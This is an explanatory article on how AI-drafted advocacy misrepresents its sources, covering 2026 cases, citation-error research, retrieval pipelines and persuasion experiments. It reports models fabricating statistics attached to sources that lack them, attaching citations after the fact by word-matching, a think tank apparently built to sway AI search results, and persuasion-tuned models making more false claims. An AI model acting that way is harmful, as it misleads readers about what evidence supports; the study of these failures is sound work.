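# How AI-written advocacy misrepresents its sources and how readers catch it

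## What it means for a source to support a claim

AI-written advocacy is persuasive writing, such as opinion articles, policy briefs, legal filings and campaign pages, that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) has drafted in whole or in part. Much of it cites sources, but readers can miss a bad citation on a quick look because the link opens and the page is on the right subject, even though nothing on it supports the claim. Human writers produce such citations too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of medical papers that put the quotation error rate at 25.4% and the major error rate at 11.9%. Most research on AI citation errors covers question answering and research reports rather than persuasive essays, so applying its results to advocacy requires some care.

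### Three cases from 2026

In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacked the US Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. He then told a reporter that "of course" he had used AI to help draft it, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, stood by the piece, saying the opinion was genuinely Druckenmiller's. The Financial Times had been stricter earlier that month. It added a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, disclosing that AI had condensed a longer draft and that the FT's editorial code forbids this.

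When writers don't disclose that they used AI, reporters turn to detection software. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran a month of guest pieces from the Journal, the Washington Post and the New York Times through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram labelled 10 of the 310 pieces as AI, meaning it judged at least 80% of the text to be AI-generated, and found AI-generated passages in another 40. Pangram's spokesperson says its false-positive rate is 0.01%. One flagged author, the Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell, replied that the essay came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against people who are not native English speakers. A detector's score is evidence about a piece's wording, but it doesn't show whose argument the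 piece makes. Readers mostly have no other clue, since an academic audit of American newspapers found that very few flagged articles disclosed any use of AI.

The Wire by Acutus presented itself as a news site with independent reporting. Johnston, who wrote *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, began looking into it in April 2026, after a "reporter" he could find no trace of emailed loaded questions to an AI policy group. The detection software Pangram flagged 69% of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. There was also evidence in the site's publicly visible code, which included a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a field for background material "for the AI to use". The site's automated editorial review marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the operators published all 42. That review covered house style as well as quotations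 and sourcing, so the mark does not establish that any particular citation was wrong.

The site's link to a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums) is an inference from a client list. A public relations firm whose president had promoted the site's articles lists the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC, Leading the Future, whose main funders are OpenAI's president and the investment firm a16z. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Leading the Future have since distanced themselves from the site. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that a spokesperson for the super PAC said it had never received money from OpenAI, although the head of its advocacy arm had told Transformer that OpenAI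 was one of his four funders.

Piro, an American advertising firm, runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy for the Israeli government's advertising agency. The institute looks like a think tank, but Piro files its reports with the US Justice Department under the law on foreign agents. The reports have no bylines, and their headlines are questions that someone might type into a chatbot. One of them, Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), is billed as a "first-party study" with verdicts on contested claims. The AI detector Pangram classed three of the articles as wholly AI-written apart from their bibliographies, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged all twelve articles that reporters tested for Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank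 in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), eleven with high confidence. Piro's co-founder describes the work as putting "accurate, sourced facts into the public record". The articles name real sources but do not link to them.

These reporters give evidence about who or what did the writing and, for Acutus and Hanover, who was behind it. None of them describes checking a cited claim against its source and finding a mismatch. Judging whether a source supports a claim requires some account of what a citation is for.

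### The promise in a citation

A writer who cites a source for a statement promises that the reader will find grounds for it there. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on getting language models to write from evidence. The researchers used different terms, such as citing, attributing or quoting, but they all wanted to let a reader trace a statement to its evidence and verify it. The more precise the citation, the less work the reader has to do. The cited evidence was a whole document in 43% of the studies, a paragraph in 40%, and a single sentence in only 12%. A citation to a sixty-page report may be sound and still take an hour to check, and a bibliography without links takes even longer.

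A claim is one checkable statement in a text, usually a sentence or part of one. A source supports a claim when a careful reader of the source would agree that its text confirms the claim.

Whether a source supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. A mistaken source can support a false claim, and a true claim can cite a source that doesn't support it. *Citation Failure* (2025) makes a related distinction for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. In a "response failure", the model's statement is wrong, so changing the citation can't fix it. In a "citation failure", the statement is fine but the cited evidence is insufficient. An editor has to change or remove the statement in the first case, but only has to correct the citation in the second.

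### How citations go wrong

The crudest failure is the fabricated citation, a reference to a work, page or quotation that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a hand-coding of 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were entirely invented, 27 garbled some details of the reference, and four attached an identifier that belonged to something else. Readers can catch most fabricated citations without reading the source, by searching a library catalogue or visiting the web address to see whether it exists.

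The other errors on the list involve real sources, and someone has to read those sources to catch them. Liu and colleagues sorted such errors into nine categories and used them to build a set of 1,453 citations to machine-learning and language-processing papers. They made most of the wrong citations deliberately, by distorting correct ones, so the proportions in their data don't show how often each error occurs in practice. But they found a published example of every category except the catch-all "other".

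A writer can cite the wrong source, a real page and perhaps even one on the right topic, but with no statement that supports the claim. Liu and colleagues call this "no evidence". A writer can also change a detail from the source, such as a number, a date, a name, or the direction of a result. In their example, the study found side effects in 30% of participants, but the writer citing it reports 50%. They class these changes as errors a reader can catch without understanding what the text means. A reader who has the right line of the source in view only needs to compare the two figures.

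The remaining failures are harder to catch because the citing sentence keeps most of the source's words. Suppose researchers report that a drug shortened illness in a trial of adults under fifty, and warn that the sample was small. If a brief repeats the finding without the age limit or the warning, every word it takes from the source may be accurate, but the result is an overstatement, a claim stronger, broader or more certain than its source. Liu and colleagues put claims with broadened scope in their own category, over-generalization. Their example is a finding about Twitter that a citing author extends to all online social media. They also list the reverse, in which a writer presents a general finding as if it held only in one narrow setting.

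A writer can often turn a correlation into a cause just by changing the verb. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares press releases with the abstracts of the studies they describe. It separates correlational claims, which use phrases such as "linked to" and "more likely", from indirect and direct causal claims, and counts a release as exaggerated when it makes a stronger kind of claim than the abstract. The models trained to detect this exaggeration did best when correlational claims were involved and worst at telling direct causal claims from indirect ones, a distinction that a hurried human reader is also likely to miss.

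Turning a source's finding into advice can also misrepresent it, which matters a great deal for advocacy. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares scientific abstracts with chatbot summaries of them. In one abstract, the researchers call their findings relevant to clinical practice and supportive of the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart trouble. The chatbot's summary says the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for patients with cardiovascular disease. In another pair, "immediate implications for government communicators" became a suggestion that those communicators consider more formal designs. Asking for accuracy did not help, and except with Claude, over-broad claims were most common under the prompt that asked for it. The chatbots were writing summaries and had not been asked to persuade anyone. A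 policy paper is meant to end in a recommendation, and a citation attached to that recommendation gives it an authority that the researchers may never have offered.

Finally, a writer can cite every source accurately but choose them all from one side, which checking each citation individually cannot reveal. Responsible Statecraft noted that the Hanover Institute describes its cited research as peer-reviewed and academic but frequently cites the Israel Defense Forces and the Israeli foreign ministry. The slant is not total, since Responsible Statecraft also found reports that go against the Israeli government's position, including one that calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents.

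*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search and research tools, therefore tests for one-sidedness separately. It counts an answer to a disputed question as one-sided unless the answer includes at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. A single token concession would be enough to pass. The test suits a document presented as a review of the evidence better than an op-ed, because readers expect only the review to cover both sides.

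### Degrees of support

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that a yes-or-no judgment of whether a source supports a claim is too coarse for readers, even when the answer is yes. They gave four commercial AI systems a paragraph about an invented company, with the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million", and asked for its revenue. A checker would pass all four answers, but they used the source differently. One system repeated the figure, another quoted the phrase around it, a third rounded to "over $847 million", and the fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes that revenue and total revenue mean the same thing to the person asking.

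No line of the paragraph settles whether the company is doing well, so the model has to decide what counts as doing well, which facts are relevant, and what overall judgment they support. Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling each statement as a direct quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction (it must be true if the source is), an induction (the source makes it likely or suggests a pattern), or something that follows only with an added assumption. Their simple example uses the source sentence "The cat sat on the mat". Theиstatement "The cat is able to sit" is a deduction. "An animal sat on the mat" follows only if the reader also assumes that cats are animals, which is harmless but isn't in the source.

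Unstated assumptions in advocacy are rarely harmless. "Cycling rose after the lane opened, so the council should build more lanes" relies on a count of bicycles, but it also assumes that the lane caused the rise, that other streets resemble this one, and that the money has no better use. Sarkar and colleagues point to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates the claim, the data behind it and the warrant that connects the two. A citation usually supports the data, even though the disagreement is usually about the warrant, and a green tick beside the whole sentence marks both as supported.

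The paper that proposes this scheme does not test it on human annotators. It warns, with reason, that almost any inference can be described as needing some tacit premise, so the last category could absorb the others. It also leaves open how to divide a complex sentence into claims and how to treat support that is spread across several passages. Experience with the error categories of Liu and colleagues suggests that people could apply such labels fairly well but not perfectly. When two annotators independently sorted wrong citations into those categories, their agreement was 0.76 on one set of 15 and 0.63 on another of 49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both annotators were researchers who had the definitions in front of them and the relevant passage already picked out.

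For measurement, though, somebody has to draw a line, and most studies draw a single one.

### A worked example

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues turn that line into numbers by means of two grids. The following brief is invented, as are its street and its sources. Suppose that a campaign group asks a model for five sentences in favour of cycle lanes, and that the model works from three documents:

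- Source A, a city traffic count: average weekday cycle trips on Harbour Street went from 1,200 to 1,560 in the year after a protected lane opened.
- Source B, a survey of Harbour Street traders: 38 of the 60 who replied wanted to keep the lane. Their combined takings rose 6% over the year.
- Source C, a road-safety bulletin: recorded cyclist injuries on Harbour Street fell from 14 to 9 in the lane's first year, while cycling on the street increased.

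The brief reads:

1. Cycling on Harbour Street increased in the year after its protected lane opened. (A)
2. Over the same year, recorded cyclist injuries on the street fell from 14 to 9. (C)
3. Protected cycle lanes increase shop takings. (B)
4. Most traders who answered a survey want the lane to stay. (B)
5. Demand for protected lanes is growing across the city. (A)

The citation grid records which sentence cites which source. Anyone can fill it in by looking at the text.

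| Sentence | Cites A | Cites B | Cites C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | | |
| 2 | | | yes |
| 3 | | yes | |
| 4 | | yes | |
| 5 | yes | | |

The support grid records which sources support each sentence of the brief, whether or not the brief cites them there. Filling it in requires checking every sentence against every source.

| Sentence | A supports | B supports | C supports |
|---|---|---|---|
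| 1 | yes | | yes |
| 2 | | | yes |
| 3 | | | |
| 4 | | yes | |
| 5 | | | |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. The brief has five citations, and three of them (1 to A, 2 to C, 4 to B) also appear in the support grid, so accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Citation thoroughness is the share of all supporting pairs that the text cites. The brief cites three of the four pairs, omitting source C's support for sentence 1, so thoroughness is 3/4, or 75%. The unsupported share is the share of sentences that no listed source supports, whether or not they have a citation. Sentences 3 and 5 have empty rows in the grid, so the unsupported share is 2/5, or 40%. For this measure, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count only sentences relevant to the question, so that an opening pleasantry isn't counted as an unsupported claim. All five sentences in the brief are relevant.

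Accuracy and thoroughness trade off against each other, and either one alone is easy to game. If the model had cited all three sources after every sentence, thoroughness would rise to 100% and accuracy would drop to 4 in 15, or 27%. If it had cited only source A, for the first sentence, accuracy would be 100% and thoroughness 25%. The unsupported share would stay at 40% in both cases, because none of the three sources supports sentences 3 and 5, which need new wording or new evidence.

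Sentence 3 shows what the new wording would have to undo.

| The brief | Source B |
|---|---|
| "Protected cycle lanes increase shop takings." | "Traders' combined takings rose 6% in the year after the lane opened. The council also repaved the street that year, and the survey cannot separate the two effects." |

The brief presents a rise that followed the lane's opening as an effect of the lane, generalizes from one street to lanes in general, and omits the repaving. But the topic and the direction of the change match, so a reader who skims the survey for "takings" will find a sentence that seems to confirm the claim. The survey would support "Takings on Harbour Street rose 6% in the year after the lane opened, though the council also repaved the street", but that version would persuade fewer people.

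The grid gives the same score to different kinds of failure. Sentence 3 distorts a finding that exists, while sentence 5 cites a count of bicycles on one street for a claim about what people across the city want, and both score zero. The entries are also judgements. *DeepTRACE* uses a language model to fill in the support grid. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the model's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.62, which the researchers call moderate agreement. A wrong entry can distort any of the three measures, though not always all of them. If a model overlooked source C's support for sentence 1, thoroughness would come out at 100% and the other two measures would not change.

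The grids also cover only the sources on the list. If the model had found and left out a fourth document that recorded a rise in cyclist injuries on the next street over, Sentence 2 would still be accurate and all three scores would not change. Only the separate test for one-sidedness would flag the brief, because all five sentences argue for the lanes, and it would do so whether or not the fourth document existed.

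## How a language model attaches a citation to a sentence

The model in the cycle-lane example started with three documents, but most real systems have to find their own. They turn the request into a search, choose pages from the results, split those pages into passages, write a draft from the passages, and link sentences in the draft to them. A bad citation can originate at any of these steps. The studies below cover question answering and research reports, not advocacy.

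A model can also skip the search and cite from memory. *MagTrace* (2026), which covers claims about magnetic order in materials, scored citations on whether the paper exists, is eligible and supports the claim. Citations from memory scored 0.425, against 0.812 after a single search and 0.867 for a full search agent. In a quarter of the checkable answers from memory, none of the cited titles matched a paper in the literature databases. When the paper existed and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time, against 5% after a single search. Searching therefore removes many fabricated citations, but some of the real papers that replace them still don't fit the claim. After a search, more abstracts failed to address the claim than contradicted it.

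### From a request to a set of passages

The model first writes a search query. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the company's agents often defaulted to long, specific queries that returned few results, so its engineers told them to start with broad queries and then narrow them.

A query can also carry an assumption from the request. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models by giving them a wrong hypothesis before they searched a collection with balanced evidence for the wrong and right answers. Accuracy fell by up to 43.5 percentage points, mostly because models gave the wrong answer outright instead of hedging. Searches by two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, tended to miss the documents that contradicted the hypothesis. Qwen3-Next tended not to open those documents, and Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened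 them but still went wrong. It is less clear whether bias was the cause. The search tool ranked documents by the words they contained, so a model that repeated the user's wording would also have got lopsided results, and trust in the user could produce the same pattern. A request for five sentences in favour of cycle lanes similarly gives the model a conclusion before it searches.

The search engine returns a ranked list of pages with a short extract, or snippet, from each. A high rank doesn't guarantee quality. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its agents consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs.

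Models often cite a page after seeing only its snippet in the search results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave seven model configurations the same search results and found that they answered without opening any page between 2.6% and 76.0% of the time, depending on the configuration. Snippet-only answers carried an unfaithful citation 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so differences between the questions may explain part of that gap. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that all five systems it compared cited mostly from search results rather than from pages they opened. Even opening a page is weak evidence that the model read it. QUEST, a research agent, opened many of the pages it cited but saw only extracts filtered for what it was looking for.

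The system next cuts long pages into passages and gives the model the few that best match the query. Writing from passages supplied this way is retrieval-grounded generation, often called RAG. Cutting can separate a sentence from the context needed to understand it. Anthropic gives the example of a passage from a financial filing that reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", without identifying the company or the quarter. In the invented survey of Harbour Street traders, a cut just before the warning about the repaved street would make the lane seem to deserve all the credit.

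Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often splitting documents into passages loses the answer to a question. With passages of 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 23 of 500 questions lost their answer before any search took place, partly because the system discarded very short leftover pieces. With passages of 140 tokens, only three did. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) changed only how the documents were split, keeping the same search method and model. Answer correctness rose from about 70% to 78%, and the system answered 65 of 99 questions instead of 49.

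Giving the model more passages isn't a reliable remedy. When Muthyam raised the number from two to five, the passages contained the answer for 80% of questions, up from 70%, but exactly correct answers peaked at 48% with three passages and fell to 37% with five. The model was small and old and could read only 512 tokens at a time, far fewer than current models, so all five passages may not have fit.

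The model then drafts the text, using the request and passages in its input and what it learned in training. A sentence can come from a passage, from training or from both, and the finished text looks the same in each case.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A model can place citations as it writes each sentence, or a second step can add them to a finished draft. Anthropic sells products of both kinds. According to a product announcement (Anthropic, 2025), its Citations feature splits the user's documents into sentences and has the model point to particular ones as it writes. In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, a lead agent finishes the report, then a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to find places for citations.

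Schreieder and colleagues found that 58% of research methods that use outside evidence retrieve it before the model writes, and 18% look for it afterwards. In another 20%, the evidence comes with the task, as when a user asks for a summary of a document.

Citing while writing takes a single pass, but it relies on the model following the citation format. Tracing the sources afterwards works with models not trained to cite, but it takes extra computation, according to *C²-Cite* (2026). *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, using the same small Llama model for nearly every method. On ALCE, a set of general questions, the advanced method that cited afterwards included 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for the one that cited while writing, and it also scored higher on correctness (42% against 21%). On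 FEVER, a fact-checking set, citing while writing reached 94% correctness but included only 27% of the reference citations, while citing afterwards scored about 75% on both measures. The two approaches barely differed on a set of scientific papers.

Two library specialists also judged samples of the output and found every claim properly backed in 78% of those with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Retrieving documents mattered more than the timing of the citations. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% when the model cited while writing.

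The FEVER figures are hard to reconcile, though. The paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 94% requires recall of at least 89%. It defines recall almost exactly as it defines coverage, but coverage was 27%. A trade-off between citing carefully and citing often is plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Adding citations afterwards has another drawback that these scores can't measure. The second step searches for a page that fits the sentence, regardless of where the sentence came from. The text may improve if this step can also delete or rewrite sentences that have no good match, but if it can only attach citations, it may cite the closest page it finds even when the match is poor.

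### Right for the wrong reason

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim. It is faithful if the model also relied on that source to produce the claim. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model has one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knows the answer, writes it down and then finds the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text. A model that looks for a source after answering may also match on the word "Berlin" alone and incorrectly cite the nightlife document.

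A language model post-rationalizes when it cites a passage that looks suitable but that it did not use to write the sentence, which makes the citation unfaithful. Citations found by searching after the sentence is written are therefore unfaithful by design. Citations added during writing may be faithful, but are not guaranteed to be.

Wallat and colleagues worry that a reader may believe a sentence because of the source beside it when the model never relied on that source. They suggest that a model should either leave such a sentence uncited or name "model memory" as its source. A reader who finds the claim on the cited page may not care how the citation got there, but writing the sentence first can also lead to overstatement. The model settles how strong the claim is before it picks a source, and a page that shares the sentence's key words may support only a weaker claim.

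To look for post-rationalization, in which a model finds a citation to fit an answer it already has, researchers took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to write cited answers, and added them to other documents. When they added the name "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage, among others, as a source for who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. Overall, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These rates exclude runs in which the original statement did not reappear, and they include any citations the model would have given those documents without the added phrase.

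### The planting test

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control for that problem. A model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one sentence and paste them at the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite, leaving the cited passage where it was. They then rerun the model with the same prompt, find the sentence that best matches the original, and record whether its citation has moved to the altered passage.

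In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that included this fact. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto a Batman television episode's plot summary that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary.

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Its citations moved for 14.0% of the claims on one dataset and for 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% on the other three. The table also gives the rates for three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model.

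| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Without a control, a rate like 14.0% could include citations that the model would have given to the altered passage anyway. This version of the test has almost no such citations. Removing the four added words restores the original input exactly. Because the researchers had turned off randomness in the model's output, the model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim.

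The control matters much more when the altered passage is one that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of that passage counts as following the planted words, the base model follows them 79% to 90% of the time. With nothing planted, the figure is 100%, because the researchers picked passages that the answer already cited. In a third version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question. This choice didn't fix the control rate in advance, so they had to measure it. Without planted words, the models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

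The three agents had learned to search through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. They were rewarded for correct final answers, and R-Search also received some reward for its search steps, but no reward depended on the citations. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ detectably from the base model on any of the four datasets. R-Search was higher on all four, but only the 3.0-point rise on RAGTruth was statistically significant, and it did not hold up in two alternative versions of the analysis.

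The experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. RAGTruth, which supplied the most claims, allowed finer comparisons. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter base model and one prompt. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches. That may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. The test covers only the questions a model answered. The agents might cite differently when they can search for themselves.

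A citation may also move for a more innocent reason. The model is instructed to answer from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. This explanation is less convincing in the Ledger case, where the pasted fragment ends before it names a role. The test can also miss post-rationalization, because a model may have attached its first citation by matching words and then have no reason to change it. The rates measure how easily a few matching words can move a citation, not the share of all citations that are post-rationalized.

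### Looking inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the model's computation because faithful and unfaithful citations can look identical on the page. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, each paired once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the useful document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how far each copy moved the model toward opening a citation bracket rather than ending the sentence.

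An early cue was the name "Uganda", which appeared in both the document and the question. The model's first layer enriches its representation of the name in the document, and that signal carries over to the name in the question. Swapping the internal state at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could reliably produce a citation. The model's representation of the answer word was not among the most decisive influences, although it should matter a great deal if the model cites the document because it took the answer from there.

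The researchers could also make the model cite more or less often. Amplifying the components that favour citation by a factor of 1.2 recovered more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening the components that citation depends on removed 9 of 13 spurious citations. On harder questions that needed several documents, the same kind of amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, so nearly all answers still failed to do so.

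Like the planting test, this result suggests that surface matches can lead a model to cite a document. But it comes from one small model answering one-fact questions. The unrelated documents were randomly chosen facts, so a matching name and real support normally went together. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would have separated them better. Van Dort and Heuss also did not map how the model produces its answers, so they can't show that answering and citing are separate processes.

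### When several agents share the work

Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, often divide the job among several models. One summarizes pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. A claim can change or lose its source at each handover.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced faulty sentences back through three open systems (MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q). They compared each sentence with the text the last agent had received. If that agent had invented something, relied on uncited material or dropped a citation it needed, they blamed it. Otherwise they went back to the agent that had supplied the supporting text and repeated the check. A language model made these judgements, and on 50 sentences its labels matched human annotators' labels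 76% of the time.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the agent that wrote research notes. The orchestrator's share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were inventions, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which ran a much smaller model throughout, 95% were inventions. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly made up a precise statistic and attached it to a source that did not contain it.

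The 84.7% figure probably understates the earlier agents' faults. The tracing starts at the end and stops at the first fault, so if a note-writer invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the tracing attributes the error to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested the agents separately, AI-Q's note-writer made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%. Extracts copied from a single page had a fault rate of only 3.8%.

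Some errors passed through several agents. One AI-Q report cited an OECD survey for figures on pension funds' investments in infrastructure. The note-writer had taken the figures from other documents but cited only the OECD report, which did not support them, and the orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation. In another case, the search tool's summary added a US Space Force commitment to share tracking data that appeared in none of the pages it summarized. The note-writer repeated the commitment and attached the addresses of real articles. The orchestrator softened it to "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases" and kept the links. The more cautious wording may make the invention harder for a reader to suspect.

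Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to help. Replacing the research notes with extracts from the cited pages raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. These gains are uncertain because there were only 50 test questions and each figure has a standard error of three to four points. The instruction did cut uncited sentences from 48% of the errors to 13%. But it can't stop an invented claim that reaches the orchestrator with a citation already attached, and the note-writer's share of the errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

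## What happens to the evidence when a model is asked to persuade

In most of the studies described so far, the model had no position to defend. An advocate starts with a position, so a model that drafts for an advocate has to find facts that support it.

The studies below measured whether the claims in persuasive conversations are true, whether answers to slanted questions cover both sides, and similar things, so applying their findings to cited advocacy usually requires some inference. None of them ran the cleanest test of how a request to persuade affects citations, which would be to give a model the same sources twice, ask it once to explain them and once to argue from them, and compare how well the sources support each text.

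### More facts, and more of them wrong

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, with three experiments and 76,977 UK adults, but it did not examine citations. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a political issue, chatted with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The models were instructed to move each person toward a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The detailed figures here come from the July preprint. *Science* published the study in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, and the abstract gives the same totals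 and main finding.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The simplest was an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others called for storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Telling the model to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

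The number of facts seems to explain much of this. Across the eight strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight strategies, its plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99.

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims and a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did.

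The most persuasive strategy, telling the model to use facts, produced noticeably less accurate claims. Under this instruction, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The instruction specified high-quality facts, but that did not help, just as similar requests had not helped with summaries of science.

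Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, then had the chat model produce at least a dozen candidate replies per turn and send the top-scoring one. In open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The drop in accuracy was larger between two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 release was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's training methods aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

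Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the 500 conversations with the settings they predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting. They averaged 22.1 checkable claims versus 5.6, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate versus 16.0% on average. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

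### Do the errors do the persuading?

One possible explanation is that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model can invent exactly the statistic it needs. Another is that models persuade by making many claims, and get more of them wrong as they make more.

The evidence leans toward the second reading, in which errors are a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. The share of its claims that were inaccurate was 2.5 points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Across all the conditions they tested, making more inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

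A cautious reader might reasonably give the fabrication test less weight than the second analysis, because the instruction to fabricate made only one extra claim in forty inaccurate, which makes it a weak test of what fabrication can do. A third result slightly supports the by-product reading. When the researchers trained open models to imitate conversations that had already persuaded people, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion did not measurably change. Greater accuracy therefore need not make a model less persuasive, at least for open models with only basic chat training.

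If false claims persuade no better than true ones, an honest advocate who deletes a false claim from a draft loses no more persuasive power than by deleting any other sentence.

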